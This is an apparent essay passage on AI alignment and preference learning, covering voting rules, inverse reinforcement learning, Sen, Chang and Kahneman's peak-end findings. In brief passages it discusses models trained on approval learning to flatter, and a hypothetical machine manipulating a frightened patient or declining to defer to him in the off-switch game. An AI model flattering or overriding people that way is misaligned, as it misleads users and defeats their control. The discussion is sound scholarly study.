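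People may also misreport what they want. Suppose an evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to each give it a 6. By giving it a 0, she can lower the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to her own opinion. If the developer used the median, her exaggeration would make no difference.

Halpern and colleagues also explain why a developer can't learn from pairwise choices which response has the highest total utility. In one hypothetical population, everybody prefers response X to response Y by 0.4 units, and so picks X about 60 percent of the time. In another, four fifths prefer X by 1.1 units and pick it 75 percent of the time, while the rest prefer Y by 10 units and almost never pick X. Overall, people again pick X about 60 percent of the time, but average utility is about 1.1 units higher for Y. A developer who had only the overall percentage couldn't tell these populations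 apart.

A learned reward can score the response that every evaluator preferred below the alternative, because one set of parameters has to fit every comparison and may fit most of them well while getting others wrong.

Some of these problems have partial solutions. Conitzer and colleagues propose asking a group of people to rank the responses to each prompt, then combining the rankings by an openly chosen rule before training. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person can reveal enough about the range of preferences to optimize whichever measure of welfare a designer prefers. They also discuss *maximal lotteries*, which choose an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery would beat the result by majority preference on average. For the 23 people above, the lottery would pick B about 64 percent of the time,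 A 27 percent, and C, the Borda winner, 9 percent.

Developers can use this research to avoid choosing a voting rule by accident, but it can't settle which rule is fair. That may depend on whether a developer cares more about broad acceptance, first choices or majority support.

### Does every method make trade-offs?

Utilitarians can reply that their critics make trade-offs too. As Russell told Gardels, someone has to make them when preferences conflict. Giving copyright holders a veto, for example, puts their interests above those of readers. A designer who sums interests at least has to state how much each one counts.

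Research on written principles supports part of this reply. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train language models, the principles either conflict or don't favor either response, so somebody has to interpret them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare the people who label this data to judges, and find that labelers have a great deal of discretion that nobody examines. Two labelers might prefer different answers because one gives more weight to reducing a patient's anxiety.

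Every method makes trade-offs, but that doesn't show that we should make them by summing preferences. Scanlon makes one without summing when he interrupts the football broadcast to rescue Jones. People may have a reason to accept losing a fair vote that doesn't apply to losing out in a calculation, especially one they never agreed to. Current alignment methods may not give people such a reason either. Schuster and Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions all fail to give morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy.

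The two sides may be closer in practice than this suggests. A rule utilitarian could support vetoes, rights and negotiated norms if they led to better results than a machine that tried to calculate the sum directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against confusing the procedure a machine follows with the standard we use to judge the outcome. The disagreement matters most in a case like Jones's, if following the norm would leave a lower total.

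### Should AI aim at people's aspirations instead?

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject aggregated preferences as a target because they think many widely held preferences are bad. About 30 percent of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. By Kazeev and Phan's count, well over two billion adults live in countries where most people reject homosexuality. People also reward flattery, so models trained on human approval learn to agree with people who are wrong.

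Kazeev and Phan propose a "non-negotiable floor". They argue that an AI system should aim at competence, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to different cultures only above that floor. It could give people different career advice depending on whether they care more about family or independence, but it shouldn't help anyone pay a bribe, even where bribery is normal. They also criticize negotiated norms, because people with bad values may negotiate norms that endorse those values.

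The evidence about flattery counts less against Russell than against current training methods. It concerns what people approve of in the moment, whereas Russell defines preferences as rankings of whole future lives. Someone who would choose a life with an honest adviser over a life with a flatterer has a preference for honesty in Russell's sense, even if she enjoys the flattery. Kazeev and Phan come close to this view themselves when they describe the floor as what people want on reflection.

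Their examples of cruelty are more of a problem for anyone who counts every preference, but the floor doesn't clearly deal with them either. They report that corporal punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and that 67 countries criminalize same-sex relations. An assistant could be competent, accurate, honest and lawful and still help enforce such laws. Kazeev and Phan reply that they use "lawfulness" to mean predictable and impartial rules, not obedience to every statute, and that separate safety limits would still apply to harmful requests. Much of the protection would then come from those limits rather than from the floor. A designer who wants an assistant to refuse to help a parent beat a child needs a reason that concerns the child, such as a right not to be beaten, or the weight of the child's own preferences against the parent's.

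## Do preferences capture what people value?

Any method of combining preferences, or of choosing which to count, assumes that each person's preferences are already known. Russell's machine has to infer them from behavior. Some critics doubt that it can, and others think that even a perfect list of someone's preferences would leave out much of what the person values.

### How a machine infers preferences

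In 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers an expert's reward function from the expert's behavior. Assistance games build on this technique. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted both to model how humans and animals learn and to obtain reward functions that machines could use. A reward function is usually a shorter description than a direct copy of the expert's behavior, and it is more useful in new situations. For example, engineers have inferred rewards from human drivers and used them to guide self-driving cars through conditions the cars had not encountered before.

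The difficulty is that too many reward functions fit. If every outcome is worth zero, then every action is as good as any other, and whatever the expert did was optimal. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing a reward function under which the expert's behavior beats every alternative by a margin. But people often fail to do the best thing, so most researchers now use the Boltzmann model, in which better options are only more likely:

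P(c) = exp(β × EU(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × EU) over all the options)

Here EU(c) is the expected utility of choice c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, A and B, the formula becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (EU(A) − EU(B)))).

Suppose Maya values taking the train to work at 5 and the bus at 4. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If β is 1, she takes the train 73 percent of the time, and if β is 3, she takes it 95 percent of the time.

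A machine can use the formula in reverse to infer preferences from choices. If it initially assigns equal probability to Maya preferring the train by 1 unit and preferring the bus by 1 unit, and assumes that β is 1, then seeing her take the train once raises the probability that she prefers it to 73 percent. After three train journeys the probability is 95 percent, and one bus journey then lowers it only to 88 percent, so an occasional slip does not overturn the machine's conclusion.

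The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as noise that averages out, but many human mistakes are habits, which don't average out. Suppose Maya means to go to bed at eleven but scrolls on her phone until one, thirty nights in a row. Under the same assumptions, the machine would conclude that she prefers scrolling, at odds of about ten trillion to one. The model is also oddly demanding. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a perfectly Boltzmann person would have to estimate the value of every option exactly before choosing among them with some randomness.

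As a remedy, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β so that a choice counts for less when a known bias probably affected it. With a β of 0.01 for late-night scrolling, thirty nights would raise the machine's confidence only from 50 to 57 percent. This seems a sensible improvement, but somebody first has to decide that the scrolling reflects a bias and the train journeys do not.

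Even if the Boltzmann model were exactly right, behavior would not determine a unique reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a proof that rewards can be recovered only up to a term that depends on the state. Suppose we add a bonus of 9 for arriving at the station and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel, so Maya travels as before. Researchers can often reduce this ambiguity by watching people in several environments.

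### The same behavior, the opposite goal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann found an ambiguity that more observation cannot remove. They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which turns the reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The machine observes only the behavior and has to infer both R and p from it.

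Suppose Harriet takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it's dry. At least four explanations fit:

| What Harriet wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To be dry and unburdened | She does what serves this goal best |
| To be wet, or burdened for no reason | She does what serves this goal worst |
| Nothing | She would behave this way whatever she wanted |
| To do, at each moment, exactly what she does | She takes whatever pays most at that moment |

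The second row reverses both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel. A machine that accepted this row would hide Harriet's umbrella on wet days. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine can already predict everything she will do, so watching her for longer would not help. They also show that without assumptions about the planner, the machine can't rule out a mistake at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

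Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it adds only two minus signs. The explanations in the last two rows are probably simpler than the sensible one, since a realistic account of Harriet would have to include all her biases in detail. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about the last two rows is easier to dispute than the result about reversal, because it is a conjecture supported by argument rather than a theorem, and the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language.

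People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that nobody can know what anyone wants. They argue that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The machine would need these assumptions too, and it could not get them from observation alone.

### Russell's reply

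Russell agrees that choices are evidence of preferences, not the preferences themselves. His example is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. Lee wanted to win but made losing moves because he could not calculate the winning ones. To interpret his moves, a machine needs a model of how people think, including how far ahead they can see, how emotion affects them, and how they fail to do what they know they should.

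In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell answered Armstrong by imagining a Garry Kasparov who wants to lose every game of chess but always does the opposite of what would achieve this. He plays superb moves by mistake, and when he wins, he tries to look miserable but jumps for joy instead. Russell accepts that this is logically possible, but says it takes away the meaning of "preference". If a player resigned every time he could deliver checkmate in one move, it would make no sense to say that he wanted to win. Someone who keeps choosing a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal does not secretly prefer the coal. Russell therefore assumes *minimal rationality*, meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one.

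The assumption of minimal rationality is a good answer to the reversed Kasparov. It is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said we need, and Russell thought the disagreement was mostly one of emphasis. The machine must make this assumption before it can learn anything from behavior, so behavior can't be the only source of information about preferences.

The third principle still has some content. If the machine assumes minimal rationality, different behavior leads to different conclusions, and the designer's own opinion about how Harriet should live doesn't count as evidence. But minimal rationality settles only the easy cases. Lighting a cigarette takes no calculation, so the assumption implies that a smoker who wants to quit prefers to smoke. Her nicotine patches and complaints are also behavior, and they are evidence that she prefers not to, so the machine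 has to decide which behavior is better evidence of her preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think *resource rationality* might help. This approach assumes that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, so their mistakes tend to be shortcuts. A machine would give more weight to a decision that somebody had thought about for a month than to one made in a second. This explains Lee's losing moves, because the winning ones would have taken too much time and effort to find. It also makes the reversed Kasparov very unlikely, since a player who wanted to lose could do so with less effort by resigning. The smoker's patches would probably count for more than her cigarettes.

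In some cases, the answer still depends on the model of the person, not the behavior. Savage would tell the machine that people who make the common choices in Allais's problem are making a mistake, while Buchak would tell it that they may be rational. Asking them may not settle it either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So two machines could watch the same person for a lifetime and learn different preferences because their designers disagreed about rationality.

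### Sen on commitment

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection to the link between choice and preference. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) described how economists say that a person who chooses x over y has "revealed" a preference for x, and then define her utility as a number that represents this preference. In this "enchanted world of definitions", as Sen called it, a person whose choices are consistent will appear to be maximizing her own utility whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant.

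Sen distinguished two reasons for helping others. If hearing about torture makes you sick, and you act to stop it, you are acting from *sympathy*, because your own welfare is involved. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from *commitment*. Because of commitment, what a person chooses can differ from what is good for her. Sen thought someone would be "a bit of a fool" if she had a single ranking for her interests, welfare, moral views and choices.

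Much of this doesn't undermine Russell's position, because he never assumed that people are selfish. His Alice can prefer to give up her holiday for Bob's operation even though it leaves her worse off. But Sen later went further. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he argues that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others. In one of his examples, an airline passenger is enjoying the sun through her window when her neighbor asks her to lower the shade so that he can see his screen and play a silly computer game. She thinks he is wasting his time, but lowers it anyway.

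She thinks that people should go along with a reasonable request, and she has no further goal. A machine that looked for one would probably get her wrong. It might infer that she likes the dark and lower the shade on her next flight, or infer that she wants strangers to enjoy computer games and buy him another game.

Sen also proposed that people rank their own preference rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) gives the example of someone who prefers lamb to vegetarian food but wishes she didn't. She may order the vegetarian dish because she would rather be a person who prefers it. Sen concluded that economists could not identify commitments by observing choices alone, and would also need introspection and discussion. Russell can accept this more easily than an economist who studies only purchases, because he counts what people say as behavior.

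Russell also uses the word "commitment", but for plans. His example is the podcast interview he is giving. He could at any moment start trading stocks or set fire to the building, but he keeps talking because he agreed to do the podcast, and he agreed because he had written a book. People narrow their options this way because nobody could work out the best signals to send to some 600 muscles for the rest of time. A machine that ignored these commitments might take his failure to trade stocks as evidence that he doesn't like money.

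### Values that don't fit on one scale

No utility function can represent the preferences of someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music. Suppose she prefers neither, and an extra thousand dollars on the lawyer's salary would not change that. If she were indifferent between the original two careers, transitivity would require her to prefer the better-paid law job to music. She therefore neither prefers one career nor is indifferent between them, which violates completeness.

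Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that hesitating between two options doesn't always mean valuing them equally. Suppose a woman is choosing between law and another career, and it is one of the hardest decisions of her life. A robot notices her hesitation and assigns both careers a utility of 50. When the law firm raises its offer by a thousand dollars, the robot raises law to 50.1 and accepts the job for her. But if she is still undecided after the raise, she didn't value the two careers equally, and the robot was wrong to treat them as tied.

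In *The possibility of parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) uses the argument to defend a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She says that two such options are *on a par* and can still be compared. To show this, she imagines a terrible sculptor who is clearly worse than Mozart. If we improve the sculptor a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo, no single small step seems able to turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, although neither is better and they aren't equal. Some philosophers are suspicious of this step-by-step reasoning because it resembles the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time.

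Ruth Chang told Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, that law, economics and ethics all assume that one value must be better than, worse than or equal to another (*Ruth Chang*, 2026). She thinks this may hold for lengths and weights, but not for values.

Thomas Raleigh replies in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that the argument works only for people who are already more attached to transitivity than to completeness. Someone who insisted on completeness could use the same case to conclude that transitivity fails. Raleigh is right, but this doesn't help Russell, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs both axioms. Whichever one the woman violates, no utility function describes her preferences.

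A better reply is that she doesn't yet know which career she prefers. Russell says he has never tried durian, which some people love and others find disgusting, so he is uncertain about his own preferences. The woman may be in the same position. Chang rejects this explanation in *Hard Choices*. We can test it in imagination with Russell's two films. If the woman watched both lives through to the end and still couldn't choose, and a slightly larger salary made no difference, her problem would not be ignorance. Some choices are probably like this and others are like durian. The difference matters for a robot because more information would help with durian, but the woman has to make up her own mind between two careers that are on a par.

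Designers can represent such gaps by giving each option several scores rather than one, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest. If law scores 8 for security and 3 for artistry, and music scores 3 and 8, neither beats the other on both. A raise might lift law's security score to 8.1, making it better than the old law job but still not better than music. The robot would then leave the choice to her. Separate scores can still yield a verdict. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* explains that particular options can be easy to compare even when the values involved lack a common unit. Justice and mercy may have no common unit, but a fair system of punishment clearly does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden who lets someone off a parking ticket.

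### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that a preference records only that someone ranks one option above another, while people usually arrive at the ranking by applying concepts such as honesty, beauty or health. Philosophers call these concepts *thick* because they both describe and evaluate something. "Better" is thin because it doesn't specify what is good about the better option.

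Suppose a friend who is about to send a bad poem to a publisher asks Maya what she thinks of it, and Maya tells her the truth. A month later, another friend reads a bad poem at his mother's funeral, and Maya tells him it was lovely. If a machine recorded only "truth over comfort" and then "comfort over truth", her preferences would look inconsistent. Her reasons would show that she cares about both honesty and kindness, and that honesty mattered more when the friend could still use the advice. With those reasons, the machine could also make a reasonable guess about what she would say to a child who had just written a first poem.

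Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person *evaluates* the options by each concept separately, *commensurates* the results as far as the situation allows, and then *decides*. The second stage may leave some options unranked. They think that choices alone may not contain enough information to reconstruct the first two stages. They suggest that language models could supply some of the missing information, because they have learned from human writing how people use words like "helpful".

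A defender of utility can point out that "truth before publication" and "comfort at a funeral" are different outcomes, and Maya can rank both highly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions over whole histories can express a great deal, including the value of keeping a promise, which depends on what happened earlier. However, such functions are much harder to learn. If somebody buys ten apples and then two oranges, an unrestricted utility function could assign 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else, which would fit the purchases perfectly but give no help in predicting other choices. The argument is therefore strongest as a claim about learning, because a machine that has learned people's reasons can predict choices it has never seen.

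### The frightened patient

Wright argues that a machine looking for preferences will misunderstand what a decision is. She imagines a patient who needs a treatment and knows it would be good for him overall, but refuses it because he is afraid of the pain. In her view, an economic account of choice can only explain his refusal as a mistake that better information would correct. Followers of Kant think it more plausible that he has all the information he needs and is giving in to fear.

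Wright worries that a preference-serving machine would decide that he "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate him into it. If he strongly preferred not to be manipulated, it would at best treat him like a child who won't take her medicine. It might help him with his fear, but only to get him treated. A Kantian machine would assume that he has chosen his own happiness as an end and needs the treatment to achieve it, but not that he has chosen the treatment. It would respect his refusal first, and then help him overcome his fear.

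She is too quick to say that Russell must attribute the refusal to a lack of information, since he lists weakness of will and emotion among the things a machine has to model. But a better model of fear makes her worry more serious. Suppose the machine is 95 percent confident that the patient would prefer the life with the treatment. It estimates a 90 percent chance that fear would make him refuse even if that were true, and it is certain that he would refuse if it were false. His refusal then lowers its confidence only to about 94.5 percent. In the off-switch game, a machine this confident of the person's preferences, and this sure that fear is distorting his answers, may have no reason to defer to him.

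Doctors generally have to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment, even a foolish one. They treat it as a decision the patient is entitled to make, not just as evidence of what he would like. Russell's machine could reach the same result if the patient cared enough about having his refusals respected, but the protection would depend on how much he cared and on the machine estimating this correctly. Wright's machine has the difficulty of distinguishing a patient who has decided to refuse from one who is too panicked to decide anything.

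### Can preferences include everything?

Russell's best defense against all these critics is that he uses "preferences" to cover everything a person cares about. If the passenger thinks people should grant reasonable requests, she prefers lives in which she does so. The patient's desire to have his refusals respected is also a preference, as are Maya's concern for honesty and the diner's wish to like vegetables. On this view, the critics have only described some of the things people prefer.

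The defense works against the charge that Russell has a crude picture of human motives. The theory still has some content, because anyone with a utility function must satisfy the axioms. No list of preferences, however long, will give the woman with the two careers a complete ranking. A person who would refuse any ordinary gain that carried even the tiniest chance of betraying a friend also violates the continuity axiom. A designer could assign the betrayal a huge negative number, but the machine would still accept a small enough chance of it on that person's behalf.

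The theory gives a designer almost no guidance, however. One engineer might treat the patient's refusal as noise caused by fear, while another treats it as the exercise of a right the patient values. Both could claim to be realizing his preferences, yet they would build very different machines. The disagreement between Kant's followers and economists would become a disagreement about how to model the human, which fewer people are likely to notice.

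### Thicker models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose to make such choices openly. They point out that a record of preferences mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in that record whether she is ambitious or is giving in to her family. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct preferences by asking what people would want with full information, as Harsanyi did, or by leaving out choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that we cannot work out from the idea of a preference what counts as full information or which conditions to exclude, so anyone who corrects preferences has to bring in a view about what is good for people.

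They are also dissatisfied with writing values down in ordinary language, as AI companies do when they instruct a model to be helpful. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, it might be helpful to provide them, to refuse, or to explain the ideas without giving the answers, and the instruction doesn't specify which the model should do.

Their alternative is a "thick model of value", which specifies what form a value must take but not which values people should hold, much as grammar limits how people form sentences but not what they say. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. People asked for a preference divide over whether she should have the abortion, and people asked for their values may offer slogans like "pro-choice" or "pro-life". The interviewer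 instead asks what they would pay attention to in choosing how to respond to her, and they might mention whether the words are kind or supportive. The method counts these criteria as values only if people don't use them merely as a means to something else, so "acquiring wealth" would not qualify.

Thick models of value could give a machine better information than clicks or ratings do, and Russell could use that information in his model of the human. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Their filter for separating values from ideological statements is also less neutral than a grammar. They classify "Follow Biblical teachings" as ideological, but a devout person may well regard obedience to scripture as the value that explains why she is kind.

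## Whose verdict counts, the self that lives an experience or the self that remembers it?

Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggest that what people feel during an experience can differ from what they later want to repeat, so a machine might have to choose which of the two to prioritize. His work questions the assumption, made by most of the critics discussed so far, that each person has a single self to consult.

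### The pleasure meter

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a hedonimeter, "an ideally perfect instrument, a psychophysical machine" that would continually record how much pleasure a person was feeling. On the simplest hedonistic view, the value of any experience, from eating an ice cream to living a whole life, is the sum of the readings during it. Mitrouchev (2023) describes about twenty years of research by Kahneman and others as largely an attempt to put Edgeworth's idea into practice.

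Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) use a series of painful daily injections to explain the case for adding up the readings. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections, a sum is the natural measure of suffering. A sum also satisfies a rule they call *temporal monotonicity*, which says that adding a painful moment to an experience makes it worse and adding a pleasant one makes it better.

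Kahneman used the term *experiencing self* for a person as measured moment by moment during an experience. The *remembering self* is the same person looking back on it and deciding what to do next. The distinction matters because the two can evaluate the same experience differently.

### Cold water

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which the experiencing self and the remembering self disagree. Thirty-two male students each went through two trials. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which is still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the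 first two to repeat.

Twenty-two of the 32 participants (69 percent) chose the long trial. None would have chosen it if they had wanted as little pain as possible. In a second version of the experiment, 24 of 37 people made the same choice.

During each trial, the students also turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The average reading after 60 seconds was about 8.4 in both trials, and it then fell by 2.65 in the long trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 students felt little or no relief and split almost evenly between the two trials.

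Kahneman and his colleagues explain such results by the *peak-end rule*, according to which people judge a past experience roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, and give little weight to how long it lasted. The table applies the rule to simplified discomfort readings, one for each half minute.

| Trial | Readings | Sum | Average | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
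| Short | 8, 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Long | 8, 8, 6 | 22 | 7.3 | 7 |

The long trial has the larger sum of pain but the better peak-end score.

### Colonoscopies

Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier found a similar pattern in hospitals in 1996. They recorded the pain of 154 patients during a colonoscopy and 133 during lithotripsy, a treatment that breaks up kidney stones, and later asked the patients how much total pain they had felt. The answers closely followed the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from a few minutes to more than an hour, but patients did not remember the long ones as especially bad.

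Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested whether doctors could use this. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument still for up to three minutes before removing it. Those extra minutes are uncomfortable but hurt less than the rest of the procedure. Patients in the extended group rated their final pain at 1.7 on a ten-point scale, against 2.5 in the ordinary group, and afterwards rated the total discomfort at 4.4, against 4.9.

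Over the next five years or so, 53 percent of the extended group came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 percent of the ordinary group. That difference could easily be chance, and it became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found. The effect was clearest among patients who otherwise had little reason to return. Of these, 43 percent came back after the extended procedure, compared with 32 percent after the ordinary one.

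This is good evidence that a gentler ending improves the memory of a procedure, but weaker evidence that people prefer more pain to less. The extended procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average, and the average pain was slightly lower, so the two groups probably suffered about the same amount in total. Also, no patient went through both versions and chose between them.

### How well the peak-end rule has held up

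In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022), Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues combined 174 results from earlier research. The peak and end of an experience correlated strongly with people's later judgments of it (0.58), while its duration had essentially no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted those judgments about as well as the peak and end did. In the randomized colonoscopy trial, average pain had a correlation of 0.56 with later judgments, compared with 0.44 for the worst pain and 0.33 for the final pain. *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018) found that the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict how people remembered a demanding mental task, but the total did not.

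The peak-end rule weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event, when people begin to rely on general knowledge about such events instead of detailed memories, according to research summarized in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026). People also largely ignore how an ordinary day ended when they judge the day as a whole. Back (2025) reports that the effects of peaks and ends depend on how researchers word the question and on whether a "peak" means a moment, a day or a week.

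These findings make the peak-end rule less special, but they don't remove the conflict between the two selves, because the average ignores duration too. In the table above, the long trial has less pain on average than the short one because its extra half minute is milder. So someone who judged by the average would also choose to add pain.

### The problem for a machine that learns from choices

Russell acknowledges that Kahneman's work calls into question an assumption of Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, that each person has a single self whose wants could settle what is good for them. People decide what to do next by remembering what earlier experiences were like, so a machine that learns from their decisions learns preferences based on memory. If it had watched the 22 students choose, it might have given them the longer pain every time.

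Russell's test of the two films doesn't avoid the problem. The students in the cold-water experiment took almost the same test on a small scale, since they lived through both options and then picked one. If people neglect the duration of an experience that lasts a minute and a half, they may well neglect the length of a film that lasts eighty years.

### Russell's reply

Russell answers that no law requires our preferences between experiences to depend on a sum of momentary pleasures. If Harriet has tried Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi, it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because a secret hedonimeter had recorded a higher total for it. Kahneman seems to have been undecided. He wrote that the remembering self "simply made a mistake" about the cold water, but also that "a theory of well-being that ignores what people want cannot be sustained."

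Russell then imagines Harriet choosing between two sequences of pleasure:

| Sequence | Sum | Maximum | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 40, 0, 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The steady sequence has the higher sum, but the one with a single great moment has the higher maximum and peak-end score. Russell says it is entirely possible that Harriet just prefers the latter, and we cannot prove mathematically that she is wrong.

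He adds that memories affect how people feel later. A wedding day, or an afternoon spent picking blackberries and making jam, can sustain someone through years of drudgery. The remembering self may take this into account, and is presumably the better judge of what a person will remember.

### Why reinforcement learning adds up rewards

Russell's reply seems to conflict with the mathematics of his own field, since reinforcement learning and assistance games both maximize a sum of rewards over time. He says researchers adopted the sum for convenience and justified it later.

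Adding up discounted rewards is convenient because a program can work out the value of a long sequence one step at a time. Suppose the rewards are 5, 0 and 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. From the last step, the value is 10. From the middle step it is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and from the first it is 5 + 0.9 × 9 = 13.1. Each step uses only the next reward and the value of what follows, so the program never has to compare whole histories.

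Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a later justification in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). They prove that a person's preferences over finite sequences of events fit a sum of rewards exactly when those preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and one more, called additivity. Additivity implies that if part of a sequence is fixed, the person can ignore that part when choosing the rest. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves a more general result that also covers discounted rewards.

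Additivity is reasonable for a delivery van's travel time, because the time it takes to drive down one street doesn't depend on how long the last one took, but it is less reasonable for pleasure. Suppose Harriet judges a day by its best moment. After a morning worth 40, she doesn't care whether the evening is worth 0 or 20, but after a morning worth 5 she does. Her preference between evenings depends on her morning, which violates additivity.

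A designer can often avoid this problem by having the machine keep track of more of the past. For Harriet, it could record the best moment so far and reward only improvements on it. Leaving discounting aside, the sequence 0, 0, 40, 0, 0 would then earn a total of 40, all from its third moment, and the steady sequence would earn a total of 10, all from its first. These totals match Harriet's own ranking.

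So a machine can add up rewards without adding up pleasures, and Russell can keep his formal models. But the machine would have to learn which parts of the past matter to Harriet, and that makes an already difficult inference problem harder.

### Where the reply works

Russell is right that people may care about the shape of an experience as well as its total. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman argues that a good life is not just a string of good years. Many people think a life that rises from misery to happiness is better than one with the same moments in reverse, although the totals are equal. Velleman's explanation is that later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, for example when someone learns from a misfortune. A person looking back might notice this change in meaning, which a hedonimeter would not detect.

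The cold-water experiment poses a harder problem for Russell than his own example does. Harriet gives up a steady pleasure to get a great one, so she gains something she could reasonably care about more. But the long trial contains everything in the short trial plus 30 seconds of pain. It is difficult to see what a student gains by choosing it, and half a minute in slightly warmer water hardly changes the meaning of the minute before.

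The student might gain a better memory, as Russell suggests. In the simplified table, the extra half minute adds 6 units of discomfort, so it would be worthwhile if the milder memory later spared him more than that. But Kahneman and colleagues report that nobody mentioned such an advantage. They conclude that the students simply chose the trial they remembered as less unpleasant. They also doubt that a student who had just finished the first 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water if somebody had offered him a dry towel.

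Many of the students were also wrong about the facts. On average, they rated the long trial as less cold at its coldest moment, though both had been equally cold. Six thought the long trial had been shorter, and nine noticed no difference in length. The other 17 knew it was longer but mostly didn't use the information. After comparing the lengths, one student muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense."

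Russell's reply therefore works well for Pepsi and for the single great moment, where Harriet knows what she is choosing. It works less well when people choose something because they misremember it or forget to consider how long it lasts.

### What should a robot do for someone who would choose the longer pain?

A hedonist would have the robot give Harriet the short trial, whatever she says, unless a better memory would make up for the extra pain. The short trial would spare her 30 seconds of discomfort, but the same reasoning would let the robot replace her Pepsi with Coke. The hedonist might also favor a longer colonoscopy for a patient who would otherwise skip the next one, since finding a cancer early could prevent far more suffering than a few extra minutes cause.

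A 2012 post on the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci's blog suggests that utilitarianism is friendlier to the experiencing self, while virtue ethics addresses the remembering self. That is true of hedonistic utilitarianism, but a preference utilitarian who relies on people's choices will usually favor the remembering self and give Harriet the long trial. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* argues that the preference view better captures our sense of individual autonomy. It also notes that the view can require a person to act against her present wishes for the sake of wishes she will have later.

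Harriet chooses the long trial now, but after 60 seconds in the water she will probably want the towel, which complicates the preference utilitarian's answer. That is also a preference, and a robot could learn it from her face or the way she pulls at her hand. A machine that serves preferences should therefore give some weight to the experiencing self, and it would need a way to settle conflicts between what she wants at different times.

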